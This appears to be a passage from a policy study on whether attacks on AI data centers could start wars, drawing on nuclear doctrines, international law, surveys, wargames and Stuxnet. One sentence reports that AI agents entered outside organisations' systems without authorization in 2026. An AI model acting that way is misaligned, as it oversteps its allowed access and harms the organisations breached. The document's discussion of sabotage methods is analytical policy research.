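Russia published its current nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, the day Ukraine first fired longer-range American missiles into Russia. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear reply to a conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state" was in danger. The new version allows one when the attack creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.

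A bombed data center would not come close to that. Russia answered the strikes on Yandex with conventional weapons. But two other conditions in the doctrine could matter even if the data center itself were unimportant:

- An enemy disables state or military infrastructure that Russia needs to carry out a nuclear response. This would apply to a data center only if it also served Russia's nuclear forces.
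- Russia receives reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or other aerial weapons have taken off in a massive attack and are crossing its border.

The second condition does not depend on the target. Russian commanders would see dozens of American cruise missiles coming and have to guess their targets. The doctrine doesn't define how many weapons make an attack massive, and Russia has not treated any of Ukraine's raids, some involving hundreds of drones, as meeting the condition.

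Moscow also says it will treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's help as a joint attack by both. Under this policy, the United States would be responsible for a Ukrainian drone attack on Yandex carried out with American help. But Putin has threatened Ukraine's suppliers without attacking them, so the doctrine is better read as a warning than as a prediction of what Russia would do. The doctrine does not mention AI or data centers.

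### China

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It repeated the pledge in an arms control white paper in November 2025. If Chinese leaders kept it, they would not answer a conventional strike on a data center with nuclear weapons, however much damage it did.

Foreign analysts doubt that China's promise of no first use is so absolute, mainly because of *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 textbook for China's land-based missile force, now called the Rocket Force. It describes situations in which China might lower its threshold for nuclear threats, such as when an enemy threatens conventional strikes on nuclear power stations, big dams, or the capital and other major cities and economic centers. Some scholars see these as exceptions to no first use. Others think the book describes only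 threats meant to frighten an enemy into stopping, which China would not intend to carry out.

Chinese officers and scholars have argued about this too. Precise conventional weapons can now destroy missile silos, so a country that waited for a nuclear attack before using its own nuclear weapons might lose its deterrent to conventional strikes. In 2013, after a defence white paper left out China's usual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, Major General Yao Yunzhu, a Chinese military scholar, wrote that the policy had not changed.

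The 2004 list predates large AI campuses and does not include data centers. One raid on a campus in Inner Mongolia would not resemble anything on the list, but a campaign against computing sites and power supplies around several large cities might resemble an item on it.

Beijing's other red lines are its "core interests". A 2011 white paper lists them as sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, reunification with Taiwan, the political system and social stability, and "the basic safeguards for ensuring sustainable economic and social development". A foreign missile landing anywhere in China would violate the first three. The last could cover the country's AI industry, although the list doesn't mention technology. Since 2021, China's defence law has also allowed the state to mobilise for war when its "development interests" are threatened. These phrases are broad enough for Chinese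 officials to apply them to whatever they consider important.

China's conventional doctrine is plainer. In its 2019 defence white paper, Beijing said that it would "surely counterattack if attacked". Its ability to do so on American soil is growing, according to *No Sanctuary*, Kim and Colby's study of unclassified sources. They find that China could use some weapons only once, at the start of a war, such as cruise missiles hidden in shipping containers on merchant ships off the West Coast, because the United States would quickly sink or seize the launchers. It could use others repeatedly, such as long-range bombers or intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. Some of these weapons are still in development.

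Kim and Colby think that Beijing might strike the United States to retaliate for American strikes on the Chinese mainland or to deter more of them. They also warn that even a small attack could shock the American public, which has not experienced a foreign military attack on its soil since the Second World War, and might unite it as Pearl Harbor did. Their study assumes a larger war in the western Pacific, so it is only indirect evidence about a dispute over one data center. But Colby now runs policy at the Pentagon, where he could advise a president considering a raid on a Chinese data center, and he has written that China is increasingly able to hit the continental United States.

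### NATO

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each ally must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". An ally could therefore meet its duty by joining the fighting, or only by issuing a statement and sending medical supplies.

The North Atlantic Treaty covers a data center in Texas but not one in Abu Dhabi. It doesn't cover one in Hawaii either, because Hawaii is outside the North Atlantic area as the treaty defines it. The large cluster of American-owned data centers around Dublin is also not covered, because Ireland is not a NATO member. Ireland would have to rely on the European Union's mutual assistance clause.

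NATO leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that a series of smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. They have never invoked Article 5 over a cyberattack. Their 2022 Strategic Concept refers to "emerging and disruptive technologies", but they have set no rule for attacks on AI infrastructure.

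European members also have reason to wonder how much help they would get. In the 2026 National Defense Strategy, quoted by DW, the Pentagon promises allies outside the Indo-Pacific "critical but more limited support from American forces". According to *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats* (Tucker, 2026), a September progress report to Congress hid "a quiet retreat from European defense". If Russia bombed servers holding Ukraine's data in a NATO country, Article 5 would apply, but a Russian commander might doubt that Washington would fight over them.

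| Power | Condition that comes closest to a strike on a data center | Mention of AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A "significant" non-nuclear attack on infrastructure could justify nuclear use | None in that passage; the 2026 cyber strategy names data centers |
| Russia | A "critical threat" to sovereignty, or a massive air attack crossing the border | None |
| China | No nuclear first use; a counterattack if attacked | None in the list of core interests |
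| NATO | An armed attack on a member in Europe or North America | None in Article 5 |

### When is a strike an "armed attack"?

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, judged by their "scale and effects". The United States rejects this threshold and claims that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence.

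Almost any lawyer would call a missile salvo against a data center in Texas or China an armed attack, even if nobody died. Minor sabotage, such as an agent setting fire to a transformer, might fall below the court's threshold but would meet the American one. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether a covert operation gave the victim the right to use force in self-defense.

By the reasoning of a 2003 judgment of the International Court of Justice, a strike on a Microsoft data center in Abu Dhabi would be an attack on the United Arab Emirates, not on the United States. Iran had brought the case after the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response to attacks on shipping during the Iran-Iraq war. The court noted that one damaged ship, the *Texaco Caribbean*, did not fly the American flag, so an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States, whoever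 owned it. The United States could still help defend the Emirates if the Emirati government asked. It would probably also claim a right to use force abroad to protect its citizens, which many other governments dispute.

The law of self-defence also allows a victim to use only the force it needs to stop an attack or prevent the next one, and states may not use force simply to punish. Retaliation in kind would be hard to justify after a single raid that was clearly over. Governments usually get around this by saying that they expect further attacks. That claim is weaker if the attacker announces that it has finished, but a government that has threatened to bomb every new AI campus gives its victim a strong legal case for hitting back.

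### Why a preventive strike is probably illegal

Article 51 of the UN Charter does not allow a state to use force in self-defence merely because a rival is building a data center, but many lawyers accept that a state may act against an imminent attack. The usual test dates from 1837, when British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", and leave no time to deliberate. A strike on an AI project that might become dangerous in two years would fail that test. Even Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was meant to prevent the more familiar danger of nuclear weapons, was unanimously condemned by the Security Council, including the United States.

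Governments have tried to loosen the rule. In 2002 the Bush administration claimed a right to act against threats even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain, and it invaded Iraq the following year. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could argue that "imminent" should mean the last moment at which a strike would still work. Under that definition, any government could try to justify a strike by claiming that its last chance had come.

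In 2004 a UN panel on collective security proposed that a state fearing a distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise force. This might work against a small state if the major powers agreed, but not against the United States, China or Russia, which are permanent members and can each veto a resolution. A state has no legal way to bomb a data center on a permanent member's soil to prevent a future danger, unless that member consents.

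A president might not care about the legal arguments. The 2026 National Defense Strategy rejects "cloud-castle abstractions like the rules-based international order", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Even so, they would affect which other governments helped.

### When is a data center a lawful target?

The rules on targets apply once fighting has begun, regardless of who had the right to start it. A strike on a data center that serves an army can be lawful during a war but part of an illegal attack if it starts one. The two conditions that Kubo Mačák applied to data centers in Russia and Ukraine come from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The site must make an effective contribution to military action, and striking it must offer a definite military advantage. Even if a site meets both, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive.

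Iran claims that the American use of AI made data centers "legitimate targets". Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) gives the argument some support. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran, and Claude runs on Amazon's cloud, which also serves Gulf banks. But a company's contract with an army does not make every building it owns a legitimate target, and Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* (2026) points out that nobody has shown that the buildings Iran hit did any of this work. The military may have used servers outside the Gulf, and Amazon's service for top-secret work appears to be physically separate from its commercial sites.

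Stanley's sworn declaration compared Colossus to a munitions plant, and munitions plants are lawful targets in war. The declaration would justify American anger at a strike on Colossus, but it would also give a Chinese military lawyer evidence that a wartime strike was legal.

The United States also considers a broader range of targets lawful than most of its allies do, including some economic targets that sustain the enemy's war effort. It used this argument to justify bombing the Islamic State's oil trade. By that standard, a commercial AI campus that generates large tax revenues for a government could be a lawful target. American officials would find it awkward to object if China applied the same standard to campuses in Texas.

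An attack on a site used only to train models is harder to justify. Lawyers generally require a concrete military advantage, not just a possible one, and a half-trained model isn't yet contributing to any battle. An attacker would have to show that the enemy's army planned to use the model.

### What the label changes

If allies agree that a strike was an armed attack, their defense treaties apply. NATO invoked Article 5 for the first and only time the day after the September 11 attacks in 2001. Australia's treaty with the United States also covers attacks on American territory, and Australia invoked it the same week. Japan's treaty with the United States obliges it to respond only to attacks on territory Japan administers, so it would not be formally bound to respond to a strike on Texas.

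China has one mutual defence treaty, signed with North Korea in 1961. If either country suffers an armed attack and is at war as a result, the other must provide military help "by all means at its disposal". An American raid on a data center in China could therefore give North Korea, which also has nuclear weapons, a formal reason to join in. North Korea would probably decide for itself whatever the treaty required, but American planners could not assume it would stay out.

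Calling the strike an attack on the homeland also gives a president more freedom to act. In the War Powers Resolution of 1973, Congress recognised that a president may send forces into combat without its approval after an attack on the United States, its territories or its armed forces. That clearly covers a strike on a data center in Texas, but it may not cover a strike on one owned by an American company in Abu Dhabi. Presidents of both parties have nonetheless claimed wider powers and acted on them.

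The words leaders choose in the first hours could make restraint harder. A president who calls the strike an act of war will find it difficult to settle for sanctions, while one who calls it sabotage, or says that investigators are still working, has more room for a limited response. Beijing would have a similar choice, though the Global Times has already published a comparison of such a strike to terrorism.

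### Deterring an attacker without telling it where the line is

Governments leave these lines vague on purpose. In the 2018 review, the Pentagon said it would keep "some ambiguity" about what could lead to a nuclear response. If Washington announced that it would retaliate only when a strike killed more than 50 people, an attacker could plan one that killed fewer. A precise threat can also pressure a government to act when it would rather not. In 2012 President Obama said that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. Syria used them the next year, and critics still fault his decision not to bomb in response.

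Ambiguity works best when both sides have some idea of what the other will tolerate. During the Cold War, the superpowers learned over decades that they could photograph each other's bases and follow each other's submarines without starting a war. Rivals at peace have no such experience with data centers. An American planner who wanted to strike could cite China's no-first-use pledge and its restraint after the Belgrade bombing. A Chinese planner could cite how little the Pentagon has said about AI and the muted American reaction when Iran hit Amazon. Although this evidence is real, either planner could badly misjudge how the other side would respond.

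Something similar may have happened in July 1990, when the American ambassador to Iraq, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that Washington had no opinion on Arab border disputes such as his quarrel with Kuwait. He invaded eight days later, and the United States sent half a million troops to drive him out. Historians disagree about whether a firmer warning would have stopped him.

A government can warn a rival privately without publishing a red line. In November 2022 the CIA's director, William Burns, met his Russian counterpart in Ankara to describe the consequences if Russia used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. To give such a warning, a government has to know what it would do. Nothing public suggests that Washington or Beijing has decided how it would respond to the bombing of a data center, or how far a rival's AI would have to advance before either government bombed a data center itself.

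## Would a cyberattack be less likely to start a war than a bombing?

A cyberattack on an AI data center would probably be less likely to start a war than a bombing, as long as it killed nobody and left the equipment mostly intact. Surveys and wargames support this, as does the case of Stuxnet, a computer worm that broke Iranian centrifuges without provoking an armed response. But an attack that mild would also delay a rival's AI less than a bombing would. If a cyberattack did as much damage as a bombing, the victim might well respond the same way to either.

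### From spying to bombing

Proponents of MAIM don't want governments to start with missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a five-step escalation ladder. The right-hand column below adds what the target would probably notice.

| Step | Their examples | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, hacking staff phones | Often nothing |
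| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Disappointing results, more faults than usual |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data center or its power plant, deleting code | A shutdown that someone clearly caused |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data center or its power plant | Explosions |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Something close to war |

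Each step's rank depends more on the method of attack than on the harm it causes. Hacking a power plant comes one step below bombing it, even if both leave the same town without electricity.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect "minimal diplomatic fallout" from some cyberattacks, because training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, and a developer might blame a failed run on a bug. They think bombing is probably unnecessary, and want states to build up their cyber options to avoid resorting to it. They expect access to be easy, since one unknown flaw in Slack, the office messaging service, or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Intruders could then poison the training data, corrupt the weights, or interfere with the software that copes with faulty chips.

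### What the public would want in return

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans respond differently to a cyberattack and a bombing with the same effects. They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens online and had each read about an attack on American infrastructure (Kreps and Schneider, in the political science publication Good Authority). The target was a power plant, according to Schneider's slides in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2018). The nine scenarios combined three means of attack (hacking, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons) with three results (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout).

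In scenarios where the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents still supported air strikes in response to a cyberattack, compared with 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find it hard to imagine a deadly cyberattack, or may find it less frightening because the deaths come days later and the culprit is harder to identify. The size of the gap is uncertain because, if the respondents were spread evenly, only about 120 people read each scenario, and chance alone could produce a difference of around 12 points between groups that small. Kreps and Schneider report a statistically significant difference overall, however.

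Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) found that people were much less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack if nobody had died, but equally willing if somebody had. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, they showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel professionally made news reports of terrorist attacks on railways. The reports varied in whether the attackers used hacking or conventional means and whether anyone died. Anger explained the demand for retaliation better than fear did.

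The two studies' findings on deadly cyberattacks differ, perhaps because one used written descriptions and the other television news, or because people judge terrorists and governments differently. Both suggest that a deadly cyberattack would lead many people to call for military action. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, also found that American casualties sharply raised support for retaliatory air strikes.

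A strike on a data center could cost billions of dollars and kill hardly anyone, so it matters how the public weighs economic damage against deaths. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, asked Americans to judge hypothetical cyberattacks that differed in several ways at once. Respondents generally supported retaliation in kind, which here would mean hacking the attacker. But they wanted the same retaliation for billions of dollars of economic damage as for several deaths, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). Whether the victim was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less. If that is right, hackers who wrecked a $38 billion campus would anger the public even if the building was empty.

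Leaders, not the public, decide how to respond to a cyberattack, and they have usually shown restraint. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reported that researchers had found it extremely rare for a cyber conflict to escalate, let alone lead to conventional fighting. Two of them, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, wrote that "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them." But most of the operations in that record were spying or minor disruption, so they are weak evidence of how a government would respond to losing its most important AI project.

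Leaders also sometimes hack instead of bombing. When Trump called off his air strike on Iran in June 2019, American forces attacked Iranian military computers, according to press reports cited by the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019). Iran played down the damage, and the two countries did not go to war.

### What players did in wargames

Wargames make people argue about a decision with colleagues and write down a plan, while surveys ask for a quick opinion. Schneider told The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'* that players don't feel the same urge to answer a cyberattack with violence. Even in the worst case, somebody has to work out whether the damage came from an attack, a mistake or a breakdown. She thinks this creates emotional distance and helps people make calmer choices.

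The largest of these experiments concerned nuclear weapons. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams at the US Naval War College, at Stanford, and in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, among other places. Just over half of the players had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

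The designers told some teams that they could hack into the neighbour's nuclear command system and temporarily stop it from launching. They told others that the neighbour could do the same to them, and told the remaining teams both things or neither.

| What the team was told | Nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the hack, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
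| Only we can hack them | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Both sides can hack | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Only they can hack us | 28% | Had no hack | None |
| Neither side can hack | 28% | Had no hack | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Teams that could be hacked but could not hack their opponent became more cautious, and many of their players said the weakness had made them less willing to use nuclear weapons. The game therefore offers little support for many strategists' fear that a government would launch its nuclear weapons early if it thought hackers might disable them.

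The danger came from teams' confidence in their own hack. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear weapons. All but four of those plans included the hack, and 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Players trusted the hack even though the designers had described it as uncertain, and over 30% of the teams that didn't have it wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players said they chose the hack because it was less likely to escalate the conflict.

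A government that thought it could switch off the cooling systems at a rival's AI data center might find a joint cyber and missile attack more tempting than a missile attack alone. It might also hack more often because hacking seems safe. Sukin, a political scientist at Oxford, found that Americans preferred cyberattacks to conventional strikes even when the expected casualties were the same. If each cyberattack carried a tenth of a bombing's risk of starting a war, but governments launched 20 cyberattacks for every bombing they would have carried out, the total risk would be twice as high.

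The game is weak evidence about how a struck state would behave, because no opponent responded to the teams' moves. Its designers gave players an unrealistically powerful hack to see what would happen in the worst case. The 21% in the table also represents only about half a dozen teams.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known case of a government destroying another country's equipment by hacking, and Hendrycks and his co-authors use it as a model for covert sabotage. A security company in Belarus found the worm in June 2010. It had infected the computers that controlled centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and it changed their speed until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of its 9,000 centrifuges. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had developed the worm together and that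 President Obama had sped up a wave of cyberattacks on Iran (cited in Healey and Jervis 2020). Neither government has officially confirmed developing Stuxnet.

Iran did not respond with force. Nobody had died, and for months its engineers didn't know why the machines were failing. No government claimed the attack, so Iran's president could say that it had caused only minor problems. Syria's silence after the raid on al-Kibar had worked in a similar way.

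Iran may have retaliated for Stuxnet with cyberattacks of its own. In 2012 hackers wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and others flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. American officials blamed Iran for both, but it isn't clear whether these were a response to Stuxnet or to sanctions and other attacks on Iran. In April 2021 a blackout hit Natanz, the site Stuxnet had attacked. Iran blamed Israel, but *In Between Digital War and Peace* calls the cause ambiguous. Within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade. A state whose AI project was sabotaged could likewise respond by speeding up its work.

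Stuxnet also delayed Iran's nuclear program only briefly. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The episode is better evidence that limited sabotage can be done without starting a war than that it can stop a program. But Iran was much weaker than the countries it suspected, and China or the United States would have more ways to retaliate.

### How much could hackers destroy?

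Hidden sabotage has to look like ordinary faults, which limits the damage it can do. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. An intruder could hide extra faults among so many. Even with these stops, Meta kept the chips doing useful work more than 90% of the time. If sabotage doubled the lost time from 10% to 20%, a 90-day run would take about 11 days longer. Corrupting the model could waste a whole run, though developers test models during training and save copies they can go back to.

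Visible cyberattacks can do more, but they are hard to prepare. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers after months inside the electricity companies' networks. Engineers restored it within about six hours by closing switches by hand. Schneider told The Record that planners can keep a bombing plan for a building on file because the building won't change much. A network changes constantly, and "something that worked two hours ago might not work". A government that planned to use a cyberattack in the last months before a rival reached superintelligence couldn't be sure the attack would still work. Lindsay (2019) says the difficulty of getting covert remote control of nuclear command systems "cannot be overstated". Most AI companies are easier targets, but they would probably become harder to hack once governments began treating their work as a military secret.

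A cyberattack that shut off the cooling would stop the work but might not destroy the chips, which switch off when they overheat. Power equipment is easier to wreck. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator by sending commands that connected it to the grid out of step. Hackers who used commands to destroy a campus's transformers could leave it idle while the owner waited years for new ones. That attack would be about as damaging as a small bombing raid and just as hard to hide.

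### Can a secret attack deter anyone?

Hendrycks and his co-authors want some attacks to stay hidden, but they also say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. It is difficult to do both, because a laboratory that blames its failed training run on a bug has lost time but has not learned that a rival objects to its work. Attackers also can't easily prove their abilities in advance, because demonstrating a hack prompts the other side to fix the flaw, as War on the Rocks points out. Schneider's slides report no evidence from wargames that cyber operations work as signals.

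In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone identifying the attacker, because a company that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back, whichever country is responsible. They also argue that a country can use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The first point is reasonable, but the second works only if the rival notices the attack and understands its purpose. The attacker could explain itself privately, but that would remove the uncertainty that helped Iran's leaders to do nothing.

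Publishing the escalation ladder has the same drawback. If Washington announced that it would sabotage any Chinese attempt to build superintelligence, Chinese officials would suspect American sabotage whenever a major training run failed, even when the cause was a bug.

Hidden sabotage could still slow a project even if it deterred no one. But the attacker would struggle to tell how well it had worked, because outsiders can't see what a data center's chips are doing.

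### Harm to people who have nothing to do with AI

Malware can spread far beyond its target. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya through a Ukrainian tax program. It reached companies around the world, delayed operations at an American hospital group, and caused damage that the White House put at more than $10 billion. Stuxnet also spread to around 100,000 computers, but it did little harm to them because its makers programmed it to act only on equipment like that at Natanz. Careful design can limit spillover, but it requires detailed knowledge of the target.

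An AI data center can be a risky target even if the malware never leaves it. A cloud campus may hold hospital or bank records on the same machines as the AI project, and its power plant may supply a city. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), also by Schneider, argues that a network's structure determines how far an attack's effects spread. An attacker without a good map of the rival's network can't promise that its attack will stay limited.

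A cyberattack could kill more civilians than a bombing. A missile that hits an isolated training campus at night might kill one or two technicians, whereas a cyberattack on the local grid could cut power to thousands of homes and every hospital in the area. Building data centers far from cities, as the MAIM proposal suggests, would protect civilians less from an attack on a grid that the campus shared with a city.

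### Break-ins that look like preparations for war

To sabotage a data center at short notice, hackers have to break in long beforehand. If the owner finds them, it can't easily tell why they are there. According to an Atlantic Council discussion of escalation, the only difference between reconnaissance and an attack is often the operator's intent. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* describes cyberspace as a place where states "set conditions ahead of future conflict".

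In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese hackers had been inside the networks of American energy, water and transport companies, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. They removed the intruders and warned the companies, but did not respond with force. If China found American code in the cooling systems of its AI campuses, Chinese officials would likewise have to judge whether the United States wanted to stop a training run or was preparing for a war over Taiwan.

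The danger is worse if the same network also serves nuclear forces. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, the nuclear policy analyst James Acton describes three ways a state could wrongly conclude that its deterrent is under attack. It could mistake spying for sabotage, malware could spread by accident to its nuclear systems, or it could blame its opponent for a third party's actions. In Schneider's wargame, one team gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked its command system.

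Investigators can often identify hackers, but it may take weeks or months. In 2026, AI agents entered outside organisations' systems without authorization, so investigators also have to consider whether any government ordered an intrusion. Uncertainty usually encourages restraint, and Shandler and his colleagues cite research finding that people are much less willing to retaliate when it is unclear who was responsible. But they describe evidence that angry people will support punishing groups that merely resemble the culprit. A government that was confident but mistaken could retaliate against the wrong country.

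The risk that a cyberattack leads to war depends on when it happens. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Healey and Jervis argue that hacking can ease tensions when relations are fairly calm but can help to start a war when one already seems close. A power failure at a leading AI campus could look like the start of an attack if it happened during a blockade of Taiwan, while in a quiet year the company might spend a month looking for an equipment fault.

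### When would a cyberattack count as a bombing?

Lawyers usually judge a cyberattack by its effects. The Tallinn Manual, a study of international law by experts convened by a NATO-accredited center in Estonia, would treat a cyberattack that kills people or destroys property on a large scale as an armed attack. Its experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. NATO has no fixed threshold for treating a cyberattack as an armed attack, and the White House has said its responses to cyberattacks won't be limited to cyberspace.

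The evidence suggests that a government would probably treat a cyberattack like a bombing if it killed people on the site or wrecked the chip halls, and if intelligence agencies could quickly and confidently name the attacker. For example, hackers might start a fire that killed the night staff. A far less harmful attack, such as corrupting a training run, would probably lead to better security and perhaps some hacking in return. Shutting down the cooling for a week might also lead to sanctions.

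It is hardest to predict how a government would respond to a cyberattack that burned out a data center campus's transformers and idled it for a year without hurting anyone. Leal and Musgrave's survey suggests that the public would want a serious response to billions of dollars in losses. But the United States responded to NotPetya with sanctions and criminal charges, although it had publicly blamed Russia and the damage exceeded $10 billion. Those losses were spread across many companies, and Russia had been aiming at Ukraine. A president might be less restrained if the attacker had deliberately targeted one campus that the Pentagon had compared to a munitions plant, and the whole loss fell there.

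## By what steps could one strike become a war, and what could stop it?

A strike on a single data center could grow into a wider war in at least six ways. Retaliation could spread to other kinds of target. The attacker might have to destroy air defences to reach the site. The site might serve the struck state's nuclear forces. Other states could join in. The struck state could respond in another part of the world. The strike could fail and the attacker could try again. A real crisis would probably combine several of these. Since no state has openly bombed a data center to stop AI research, the evidence for all six comes from other conflicts.

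### Retaliation that spreads to power stations and bases

Suppose the United States bombs an AI campus in China, and China responds by bombing one in Texas. The two governments could stop there, with similar losses. But the easiest way to disable a campus is to strike its substation, which may also supply a town. If the Chinese missiles cut off power to 50,000 Texans, American officials could call the strike an attack on the grid and hit Chinese power stations.

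Generals would have another reason to widen the fighting. Bombing a rival's data center in return would punish the rival but would not prevent its next raid. Destroying the airfields, ships or missile launchers used in the first raid might prevent another, so their staffs would probably propose those targets from the start.

Each government would also know its own losses much better than the losses it had caused. Suppose each side overestimates the last blow it suffered by 30% and returns what it thinks it received. After six replies, the blows would be nearly five times as heavy (1.3⁶ ≈ 4.8), although both governments believed they were only getting even.

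The clash between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the best evidence for this path. India described its attack on Pakistani air defences as a matching reply, and within two days both countries were hitting airbases. Russia and Ukraine traded strikes on data centers for weeks in the autumn of 2026 without a similar escalation, but they were already bombing each other's energy systems.

The exchange could end early if both leaders can claim success, as the leaders of India and Pakistan did in 2019, or if the first reply is deliberately less damaging than the strike. But a leader whose country had just lost a $38 billion campus might struggle to defend a smaller reply in public.

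### A raid that must first get past air defences

An ordinary cruise missile flies at about 900 kilometres an hour, so one aimed at a data center 1,000 kilometres inland would spend more than an hour over defended territory. Before launching it, planners might want to destroy the radars, anti-aircraft missiles and fighter bases along its route. For similar reasons, American planners in 1962 doubled the number of sorties they wanted for an air strike on Cuba.

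Commanders in the struck state would lose radars before they knew the attacker's aim. An air force that planned to bomb for weeks would also begin with the radars, so the first hour of a limited raid could look like the first hour of a general war. The commanders would have to decide whether to wait until they saw where the missiles landed or to use their own aircraft and missiles before they lost them. China keeps many of its missiles on mobile launchers, which are hard to find, so waiting would be easier for those forces, but its airfields and ships in port would be more exposed.

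The American raid on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 offers limited reassurance that a raid on a major power could be as brief. American bombers could fly in, hit three sites and leave because Israel had already spent nine days attacking Iran's air defences, and nobody would do the same before a raid on China or the United States.

An attacker could avoid this path with weapons that don't need a cleared route, such as stealth bombers. Small drones launched from nearby trucks, like those Ukraine used against Russia's bombers, could burn a campus's transformers, though probably not all its chip halls. But a government that found one such truck would have to search for others, and might suspect that some were parked near its nuclear missiles.

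### A site that also serves nuclear forces

Posen's argument about inadvertent escalation also applies to command systems, meaning the radars, satellites, communications links and computers that warn of attacks and carry orders, because some of them serve conventional and nuclear forces alike. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways in which a conventional attack on one could start a nuclear war that nobody wanted:

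- Crisis instability. The struck state feels the pressure Posen described, to use its nuclear forces before it loses them.
- Misinterpreted warning. The struck state sees an attack made for conventional reasons as preparation for a nuclear one.
- The damage-limitation window. The struck state fears that if it waits, it will lose the ability to limit the harm of a later nuclear war, for instance by destroying enemy missiles before launch. It may feel pressed to act while it still can.

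Acton later added a preface to correct a misreading of the third point. He does not believe that the United States could deprive China or Russia of the ability to retaliate, but he worries that American leaders might be reluctant in a large war to give up the option of trying, partly because they might not understand how badly it would work.

*For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) gives four reasons why the danger is growing. Conventional weapons can threaten more command systems than before, and those systems increasingly serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The United States has fewer backups than it had in the Cold War because it cut costs, though public sources don't show whether China and Russia did the same. All three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on an enemy's command systems. China also seemed to be considering launching its missiles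 on warning of an attack instead of waiting for the first explosions. That policy would give Chinese leaders less time to find out what an attacker was aiming at.

Acton writes about radars and satellites. His argument would apply to an AI campus only if the campus did work that nuclear commanders rely on, such as sorting satellite images or checking warnings. That is becoming more plausible. According to an essay for the Modern War Institute, America's nuclear command network has more than 250 systems, and the general in charge of American nuclear forces told senators in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It remains unclear how closely the United States will connect its AI systems to that network.

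A Chinese campus might train commercial chatbots in most of its halls while one hall processes radar tracks for the missile force. American planners might know only about the chatbots. If the United States struck the campus, Chinese commanders would lose some of their radar picture while American missiles were in the air. They would know what the hall did, and they might assume that the Americans knew too. If the strike came during a dispute over Taiwan, they might also be dealing with limited attacks on their command systems, carried out by hacking or with anti-satellite weapons. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* argues that such attacks are attractive early in a crisis because the public and other countries don't see them.

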